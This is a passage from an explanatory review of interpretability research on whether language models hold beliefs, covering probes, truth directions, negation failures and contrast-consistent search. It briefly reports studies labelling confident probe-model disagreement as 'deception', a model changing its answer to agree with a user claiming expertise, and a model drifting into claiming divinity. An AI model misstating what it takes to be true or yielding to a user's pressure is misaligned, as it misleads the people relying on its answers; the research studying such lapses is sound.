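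Later work has supported the relabelled board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own, and reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses probes for the board to check its explanations of individual neurons. But Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the network often arrives at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which even the better labels don't explain.

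The network almost never predicted an illegal move, so it was unlikely to be wrong about a fifth of the squares. The error probably came from the probe or its labels. Researchers could work out the real position after every move, so they could relabel every square and test the new probes against the rules of the game.

Nobody can do this for beliefs. Suppose a probe trained on true and false sentences disagrees with the labels a fifth of the time. The researchers may have chosen the wrong target, or the model may be mistaken about those sentences, and there is no list of the model's real beliefs to check against. Even a probe that agrees with nearly all the labels may have the wrong target. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies the Othello lesson here, suggesting that labels such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts"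 might match "true" on most of the sentences in a dataset and still give different results elsewhere.

### What researchers have meant by "belief"

Researchers have used the word "belief" for at least six different things. Suppose a model reads a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and then Ben moves them to the kitchen.

| What "belief" refers to | What a researcher would look for |
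|---|---|
| A fact stored in the weights | The general knowledge that people look for things where they left them |
| A truth direction in the activations | Whether "The keys are in the kitchen" falls on the true side |
| A stated probability | The number the model gives when someone asks how likely it is that the keys are in the kitchen |
| A running estimate | The shift from "drawer" to "kitchen" after the sentence about Ben |
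| A representation of someone else's belief | Anna's mistaken view that the keys are still in the drawer |
| An answer readable partway through reasoning | The point at which "kitchen" becomes readable while the model is still working out its reply |

Two teams could therefore examine the same activations, report "drawer" and "kitchen", and both be right.

The Eiffel Tower edit described earlier is an example of looking for beliefs in the weights. Chalmers notes that the method behind it determines what a pattern represents almost entirely from its effect on the output. The result is evidence of which part of the network contributes to certain answers, but much weaker evidence of whether the model is taking anything to be true at a given moment.

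Researchers who look for truth in activations are asking that second question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models' internal states carry much more information about whether their outputs are true than researchers had recognised. This information can help detect errors, but that doesn't settle whether it is the model's own judgement of what it has written.

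**Stated probabilities.** Researchers often treat the probability a model gives as its belief. Smolin and Wilder treat it as one noisy measurement of a hidden number z, which also affects the model's decisions. For each yes-or-no decision they fit a curve of the form

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Take the decision whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and suppose that a is 2.2 and b is 2. (These values are invented.) The model is then equally likely to answer yes or no when z is about 0.25. It orders the test about 90% of the time when z is 0.5, and about 10% of the time when z is 0.1.

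This z is the single number described earlier that predicted the strongest models' remaining answers well. For those models, predictions from z put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Stated probabilities measured z fairly well, especially in the strongest models, which gives some justification for using them to predict what a model will decide. But z is a summary of the model's outputs, and the predictions work without anyone finding it in the activations.

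In the Bayesian sense, a belief is a probability that changes as evidence arrives. Suppose a reader thinks a story is equally likely to be a comedy or a tragedy, then reads a kind of sentence that is three times as common in tragedies as in comedies. Bayes' rule raises the probability of tragedy from 1/2 to 3/4.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of updating. After each sentence of a story, they asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how well each of six emotions, such as happiness and fear, applied to the story so far. To get a score for each emotion, they multiplied each possible rating by the probability the model gave it, added up the results and divided by 10. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The happiness score fell and then recovered.

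They also recorded activations while the model processed the story without any question about emotions, and linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings well. Emotions that were close together in the ratings tended to be close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. Literary genres gave a similar result, but arbitrarily chosen concepts had no such clear structure. Changing the activations shifted the ratings in ways that the layout of the emotions helped predict.

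This is good evidence that the model represents a story's emotional tone and uses that information when it gives a rating. It is weaker evidence of a credence. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5, as it might for a mildly happy story, or that it puts half on 0 and half on 10, as it might if it couldn't classify the story as happy or unhappy. A credence is supposed to distinguish these cases, but the averaged score is the same for both.

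**Someone else's belief.** *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, by probing models of different sizes for representations of other people's beliefs. These representations were better in larger models and in models with additional training. Control tasks suggested that the probes were not merely picking up accidental correlations, but changes to the prompt easily disturbed the representations. Targeted changes to the activations corrected some of the models' wrong conclusions about what people believed.

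This supports the claim that models represent what Anna thinks. It doesn't show where the model itself takes the keys to be, and a probe for Anna's belief would have failed if it had returned "kitchen".

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes an attempt to read the final answer early. Gemma-3-27B worked through 500 questions with two possible answers each, and the paper used linear probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations at single tokens. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10.

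The post concludes that the model probably uses its written reasoning as a scratchpad and works out the answer near the end. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only when a linear probe can read the correct answer from one token. The probe could have missed a view spread across several tokens. The labels also recorded the correct answers instead of the model's eventual choices. Gemma answered about 86% of the questions correctly, so even a probe that read its opinion perfectly would have scored only about 86%. The answer also became readable earlier when a different prompt told the model to choose an answer first and then state its confidence.

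Smolin and Wilder also stopped a model partway through its reasoning and questioned several continuations from the same point. They found that its inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it deliberated, whereas the probing experiment suggests that there is little to find before the reasoning ends. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. But both results could be right even for the same model and questions, because a model might be able to give a sensible probability when interrupted without having stored one at the token the probe examines.

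### When a model's answers and its probes disagree

A better way to test whether these targets give different results is to use two of them on the same model and the same questions. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) did this with the model's answers and truth probes. Earlier studies had often found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. In a talk on the paper, co-author Stephen Casper gives a typical case in which the model is about 70% accurate and the probe about 75%. That gap alone doesn't show that the model knows the answer to about 5% of the questions and says something false anyway.

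To find out, the researchers compared the probability that the model gave to the right answer with the probability that the probe gave it. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- **Deception:** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.
- **Confabulation:** either the model or the probe is confident while the other is uncertain.
- **Heterogeneity:** the two do better on different questions, as one would expect of two different methods of prediction.

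The label "deception" is loose, as Casper acknowledges by putting it in quotation marks, because confident disagreement doesn't show an intention to mislead. These cases were rare in the few models and datasets the study covered, where confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for far more of the disagreement.

A probe can score higher than the model even when there is no hidden knowledge to find. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are easy, and both the model and the probe get them right. Both have low confidence on the other 50. The model slightly favors wrong answers on these and gets 20 right, while the probe performs at chance and gets 25. The probe then scores 75 to the model's 70, although it was never confident on a question the model got wrong.

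In the real experiments, much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a probability of 0.7, that answer was right about 70% of the time, whereas the models' probabilities were less reliable. But the comparison was unfair, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples of the task, while the model had to answer without any. When the researchers trained the model on true examples from the same dataset, its answers beat the probe's.

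Training changes a model, so this last result doesn't show what the original model believed. But it removes the main reason for thinking that the probe found information that the model contained but didn't express. Casper also reports that combining the two methods can work better than using either alone, so each must capture something useful that the other misses.

More recent experiments have found much larger gaps. In Ding and Zhang's imaginary worlds, probes nearly always recovered the right answer while the models themselves did little better than chance at best, a difference that is hard to attribute to a few close calls. Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis tasks showed that even two kinds of output, stated probabilities and decisions, can be inconsistent. Neither finding restores the simple explanation that the model is lying, because a model can fail to use information it has, just as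 a person can briefly forget a name without deceiving anyone.

### How two teams can both succeed and still contradict each other

These cases suggest a general argument about searches for belief:

1. A network's activations contain many patterns that a probe can read.
2. A search reports a pattern if the pattern meets its criterion.
3. The criteria that researchers now use select different patterns.
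4. Two teams can therefore each succeed by their own criterion and report contradictory beliefs for the same model.

The claim that activations contain many readable patterns is the safest. In the Othello network, probes can read the colour of each disc, whose disc it is, and whether it has just flipped. But readability shows little, because probes can also read patterns in an untrained network. Linear probes on such a network misclassified about 27% to 29% of squares, compared with about 47% for guessing "empty" every time. They were picking up information about the moves that survives even in a network with random weights.

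Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a correction for this. Each probe score should be compared with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well anyone could predict it from the whole input. The useful figure is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a small network had to combine the results of several studies. When the data became less informative, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The score therefore went from 78% to 82% of the way from floor to ceiling. By that measure the network was doing about as well as before, although the drop in the raw score alone would suggest that it no longer represented the quantity being probed.

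Garg then re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including those about Othello and truth. Some held up against a floor based on the input text alone, while the text largely explained others. Floors like these would reduce the number of patterns that deserve attention, but they cannot identify which one is a belief, because patterns that track other people's beliefs or the mood of a story may also exceed the floor.

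Searches sometimes fail, so the claim that a search finds whatever meets its criterion needs some qualification. The linear probes, for example, failed on the colour labels. But that failure also depended on the target, so a negative result should be interpreted as carefully as a positive one.

Researchers can also make a criterion stricter. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six researchers, recommends listing the relations that a concept should satisfy and then searching the model for features that satisfy them. This resembles a way of defining the terms in a scientific theory. For example, a toy theory might consist of three claims: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. One can then define "electron" and "charge" as whatever makes those claims as true as possible. Hänni acknowledges that something convoluted might fit just as well, and suggests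 searching only among features that the model has learned to use and adding another requirement whenever someone thinks of a rival that meets the existing ones.

This should work against rivals that somebody has thought of, though acceptance, a rival that Friedman and Duede propose, would be hard to exclude. People *accept* a proposition when they act on it without necessarily believing it, as when a barrister proceeds on the assumption that a client is innocent. Acceptance can influence what someone says, extend to many subjects and be fairly consistent, so a state that passes those tests could be either acceptance or belief. But belief should respond to evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake, and the barrister may drop the assumption after the trial. To tell them apart in a model, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately, and training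 a probe on a fixed list of true and false sentences varies neither.

The evidence is most divided on whether current criteria select different patterns. Several results suggest that some of them converge. A single number predicts many of the strongest models' answers and decisions, and Bigelow and colleagues' probes agree closely with the ratings a model gives. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the convergence also increases with capability, so criteria that selected different patterns in the models of 2023 may diverge less in better ones. If all the reasonable criteria eventually gave the same readings, it would hardly matter which of them defined belief.

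That hasn't happened yet. Smolin and Wilder compared outputs only with other outputs, so we don't know whether a truth probe would agree with them. Ding and Zhang's models were not consistent in this way. Some targets will never converge because they concern different things. As long as Anna hasn't come home and looked in the kitchen, even a more capable model should represent her belief about where the keys are as different from its own.

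So two teams can each succeed and seem to contradict each other without either having made a mistake. In Othello, the conflict disappeared once researchers knew how to convert one set of labels into the other by checking whose turn it was. Beliefs may sometimes allow a similar conversion. For instance, Smolin and Wilder's curves convert a degree of belief into the chance of a particular decision. Relating a truth probe's output to a model's answers looks harder, because each can be right about questions the other gets wrong.

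After one of Ding and Zhang's models processes a prompt describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, a search of its weights would presumably still find the claim that smoking causes cancer. A probe on its activations would indicate that smoking prevents it, as the prompt implies. Asking the model would produce an answer no more reliable than chance. All three results could be accurate, but if each were described as the model's "belief", a reader would reasonably assume that at least two were wrong.

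## Probes trained on true and false sentences

Researchers most often look for a model's beliefs by training a probe on sentences that people have labelled true or false. These probes easily score well, but their scores are hard to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Experiments with labelled sentences mainly test accuracy and uniformity.

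### Accuracy and uniformity

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Many yes-or-no readings should match the facts, and credences should do well under a rule such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. A model that plans a good rail trip to Lyon presumably has some accurate information about where Lyon is. If the state a probe reads is usually wrong about such things and the trip is still good, something else must explain the success, and there is little point in calling that state a belief.

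A fair test of accuracy uses only questions whose answers the model should have learned from its training text. Similarly, someone interpreting an unfamiliar language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy.

One could require a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. Developers could fill a model's training text with convincing falsehoods, and a model that believed them would be mistaken but reasonable. Lewis's principle of charity, on which a person believes roughly what we would believe given their evidence, is closer to this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein call the position tenable but choose accuracy for two reasons. Truth is easier to check, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. True beliefs also explain success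 better than merely reasonable ones. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might suit models trained on artificial text.

Uniformity requires both the representation and the method of reading it to stay the same across subjects. A probe that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails this requirement. So does a direction that marks truths about cities at one end and truths about numbers at the other, because a researcher would have to know when to reverse the reading. The requirement is mostly practical. Researchers can train a probe only where they know the answers, but they want to use it where they don't, for example to check whether a model that interviews job applicants really considers a candidate suitable.

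### The negation test

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe the method, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They ran the sentences through OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and trained small neural networks as probes to predict from the activations whether a sentence was true. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so the fairly impressive scores were evidence of some uniformity across subjects as well as accuracy.

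Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added 10,000 sentences about capital cities. Their probes also did well, with accuracy ranging from 69% on sentences about elements to 97% on sentences about capitals. Then they inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

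| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the last column did only a little better than chance, even though their training data included the original versions of the facts in the test, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. Results were similar for sentences about companies, where accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56% and extra training raised it to 57–63%.

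Someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun will reject the sentence "The earth does not orbit the sun." A probe that misclassifies the negated sentence is therefore unlikely to be detecting a belief about the original. The scores below 50% are the most informative. A probe whose output was unrelated to truth would be right about half the time, so these probes were detecting something that often led them to the wrong answer.

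### How a probe can do worse than chance

An invented example with two-number activations shows how this can happen. A probe scores a sentence along a direction by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. A positive score means "true".

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
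| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first number encodes whether the sentence is true. The second encodes whether the sentence pairs Paris with the right country, regardless of whether it contains "not". These two properties coincide in the two affirmative sentences, so a probe fitted only to those sentences can rely on the second number as well as the first. One simple fitting method subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones, which here gives (2, 4), a vector along (1, 2). This probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negations incorrectly, because the second number outweighs the first. A probe along (1, 0) classifies all four correctly.

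Adding negations to the training data helps only if there are enough of them. If a share n of the training sentences are negated, subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 2(1 − 2n)), and the score for "Paris is not in Peru" is

1 − 4(1 − 2n)

which is positive only when n is more than 3/8. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated sentences made up about 3% of the training set. That may be part of the reason why they helped so little, although real activations are much messier and a neural network can learn from rare examples in ways that this formula ignores.

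### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann think that negation is only one case of a general problem:

1. To train and test a probe, researchers need sentences that they can confidently label true or false.
2. They therefore have to use settled facts, and leave out sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices".
3. Settled facts are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.
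4. A probe that reads one of these rival properties will therefore score about as well as a probe that reads truth.
5. So a high score cannot show which property the probe reads.

They compare this to training a classifier on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the background and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

The premise about settled facts is stronger for some rivals than for others. Researchers can rule out "true and contains no negation" by adding negations, and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" by rewriting the sentences. They could test for "widely believed" with common misconceptions. "Accepted by experts" is much harder to rule out, because the test would need true sentences that experts reject, and nobody could label such a sentence true with confidence.

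Labelling mistakes can favour a probe that detects something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the sentence that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but is not clearly true. If the sentence is labelled "true", a probe for what appears in textbooks will match the label, but a probe for truth may not.

A model could keep track of what experts accept without agreeing with them, just as a flat-earther can know exactly what astronomers think. The difference would hardly matter if the model simply trusted experts, as it might, because its beliefs would then match theirs. To find out whether the model agrees with experts or only tracks their views, researchers would have to study what it does with the information.

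Levinstein and Herrmann give another reason not to equate a probe's output with the model's credence. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. A probe can likewise be accurate without reporting what the model believes, because training rewards any rule that gets accurate answers from the model's activations.

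### Truth directions and negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to answer some of these objections in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple sentences about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, along with negations and combinations using "and" and "or", and ran them through three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They then plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the two larger models, true and false sentences about a single topic separated clearly.

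The directions separating true from false sentences did not always match across topics. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the smallest model grouped sentences by superficial features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences separated in both sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions matched. Negation produced a similar progression across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The direction separating true from false sentences about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later layers, and finally the same.

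Marks and Tegmark suggest that a network contains a feature that matches truth in all sentences and others, such as "close association", that match it only in some. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated even when adding "not" to a sentence changes whether it is true. This would explain why training probes on sentences together with their opposites made them work better on other kinds of sentences. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish vocabulary sentences with more than 95% accuracy.

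Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes were only detecting how probable a sentence was. For affirmative sentences about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the sentence. For the negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on negated sentences like these, while truth probes did much better, which rules out probability as the full explanation. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple sentences cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

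Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it works out which kind of passage it is reading. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and later began to separate true statements from false ones along a line. This gives some reason to expect a general truth direction. It also suggests another rival interpretation, that the direction represents what a reliable author would write, since tracking that would improve predictions in the same way.

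In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failures with two directions. A general direction separates true from false sentences, whether affirmative or negated. A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but reverses true and false for negated sentences. In the invented example, these directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The researchers found both directions in several models, and a classifier based on them distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

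Bürger and colleagues concentrated on one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer and found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true sentence a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false sentence scores higher than every true one. In the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negations was close to 0, and they began to classify both correctly only in the middle layers. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for the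 general one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

The polarity-sensitive direction looks like a stage in the calculation. A model may first represent the association between Paris and France and only later process the "not". A researcher who stopped at layer 7 would conclude that the model had no general truth direction, and one who looked only at layer 25 might miss the polarity-sensitive direction.

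This doesn't fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues proposed that whether a probe works on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones about the same topics, using a series of increasingly capable models. Poulis and colleagues report that probes generally performed well after simple logical changes. Levinstein and Herrmann's model, LLaMA 30B, came out before most of the models in these studies, so its age may be part of the explanation. The choice of probe and the greater variety of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences may also have mattered.

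Negation in the question can still reduce a probe's performance late in a network. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from models answering the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when they changed "correct" to "incorrect", although the proposed answers were the same. They then compared activations for the same item under different instructions, found the few directions (typically eight) that accounted for most of the differences, and removed those directions from the probe. This raised the AUROC to 0.802, almost the same as for a probe trained on the new question.

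Jang and colleagues also trained the probe to match the model's ordinary answers instead of the correct ones. After the same correction, it recovered the model's original judgment even when the negated question led the model to express the opposite. Recovering the model's judgment is more relevant to belief than agreeing with the facts, since a probe for beliefs should also recover the model's mistakes.

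### From one subject to another

Negation tests whether a probe works when the wording changes. Uniformity also requires it to work when the subject changes, and the evidence that probes do this is mixed. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model's answers were correct on several question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset worked poorly on the others, and the directions they found were nearly perpendicular to each other.

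Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had more success with simple statements. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

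A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But probes trained on them did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) in two other cases. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements were the ones that broke the user's expectations.

These failures aren't necessarily evidence against a truth direction. If a user has a doctorate in mathematics, their answer to a math question is some evidence about the correct answer, so a model that adopts it may have changed its belief instead of lying. When the dishonesty is pretended, the labels record whether the model met the user's expectations, which a probe for truth shouldn't track.

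The successes raise a different problem, because a probe can satisfy uniformity so well that it looks less like a probe for belief. People generally believe that Frodo carries a ring to Mordor in a novel, not that anyone really did so. A direction that groups "Frodo carried a ring to Mordor" with facts about water and honest testimony to a jury may represent something broader than truth, such as being the correct thing to say in the circumstances.

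Ying and colleagues argue that a probe trained on one subject may transfer poorly even if a general truth direction exists, because the probe may pick up a mixture of general and specific directions. When they trained a single probe on all their data, including the two difficult cases, it did well on everything. After removing several general directions, they still found others that worked for only one subject. They conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist.

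They also question the usual way of comparing directions. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B contain 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions, so the ordinary angle between two probes depends heavily on dimensions that hardly affect any classification. A measure that gave more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary most accounted for 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Near-right angles like those that Azizian and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of separate truth codes than they seem, although this criticism doesn't affect the probes' failures to transfer.

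A probe's success on several subjects is also weaker evidence of a unified code than it seems if the probe was trained on all of them together. Suppose a network stored truth about cities only in the first of two numbers, as (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, and truth about arithmetic only in the second, as (0, 1) for true and (0, −1) for false. A probe for one subject would be useless on the other, but a probe along (1, 1) would classify all four correctly. The network would still have two unrelated codes, which the probe's training had combined into a single direction. Testing a probe on subjects missing from its training data is more informative. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer.

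A probe can fail on harder sentences even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". On these, a probe trained on a two-city version of the task had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version, so the information was present but the first probe did not detect it. Probes had similar trouble with arithmetic involving two or three operations, but there even probes trained on the harder sums did poorly, so the model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. Accuracy does not apply where the model has no answer, so the counting results are better evidence against uniformity than the arithmetic ones.

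### How the preceding text changes a reading

Researchers usually train truth probes on isolated sentences, but people would want to use them during conversations. A belief should change in response to relevant evidence but not irrelevant text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes for both properties in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. One prompt says that a picture shows four children playing in water, then says that the children are wet. The probes generally gave the second statement a higher probability when the first supported it and a lower one when the first contradicted it.

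For many probes trained without any preceding statement, an unrelated statement or random characters also moved the reading, by about as much on average as a relevant statement did. Training with relevant statements present reduced this to roughly half in the best cases. So only part of the probes' sensitivity to context resembles a response to evidence.

Instructions in the prompt also affect how well probes work. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the best truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones, and the original probes failed at some layers. But with the question added, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities. Asking for a judgment may make the model represent truth more similarly across subjects.

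Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest changes, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's readings also reversed. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples to make it track the facts in both situations.

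The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appears to discuss its own consciousness. In another, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's readings reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed too, from 78% correct on questions about chakras at the start to none correct after the conversation. Science fiction stories on unusual topics had much less effect.

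Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and are reluctant to call this a change of belief. On either view, a researcher who knows what a direction means for isolated sentences cannot assume it means the same thing ten exchanges into a conversation. The problem is harder to notice because the general science questions stayed stable, so a researcher who used them to check the probe would find it working normally.

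### Beliefs in several pieces

If truth has no single direction, it is unclear whether a model still has a belief representation. The two directions for negation are an easy case because the polarity-sensitive one seems to be a step towards the general one. A researcher can therefore read the general direction in a suitable layer and ignore the other.

A network that used different directions for cities, arithmetic and chemistry would be a harder case. Herrmann and Levinstein say it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also expect the standard to become easier to meet as methods improve. Marks and Tegmark found that truth becomes readable in later layers when sentences combine more claims. With a theory that predicted where to look for each kind of sentence, one method could cover them all, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as uniform.

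Researchers can apply a rule such as "use a later layer for a sentence with more parts" to sentences that nobody has tested, but a list of separate probes for separate subjects does not help with a new subject, which is where people most need to know what a model believes. The current evidence supports something in between, a fairly general direction for simple statements, with exceptions that researchers have mostly discovered by testing and could not have predicted.

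Friedman and Duede doubt that even a reliable collection of truth directions would resemble human belief. They suggest that having a direction for representing truth that went unused, or served only a few cases, would be very unlike our own mental life. But some philosophers think that human beliefs are also fragmented, so different situations bring out different beliefs in the same person. A student might use a formula correctly in a physics exam and forget it when fixing a bicycle. Few people would conclude that the student has no beliefs about physics, but finding out what the student believes would require asking in more than one setting.

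## Coherence as the mark of belief

A truth probe that needs labels can be trained only on settled facts. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

If "Cats are mammals" is true, then "Cats are not mammals" is false, so the probabilities of the two sentences should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to follow rules like this. They hoped that searching for a feature that does would find what the model takes to be true, even on questions where people are wrong or have no idea. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as one of four requirements for belief, while Burns and colleagues use it alone to find beliefs.

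### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and never uses the correct answers. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Only one text in each pair is true. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activation at the end of each.

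The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes", and partly because one text is true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". In this invented example the averages are (6, 0) and (2, 0):

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (6, 1) | (0, 1) |
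| Are snakes mammals? Yes (false) | (6, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? No (true) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first number reflected only the last word, and it drops out. The second number matches truth, and it survives.

Next comes a linear probe that converts each adjusted activation into a reading between 0 and 1. Call its reading y for the "Yes" text and n for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

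consistency penalty = (y + n − 1)²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of y and n)²

| y | n | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both penalties are necessary because a probe could score perfectly on consistency by giving 0.5 to everything, and on confidence by giving 0 to everything.

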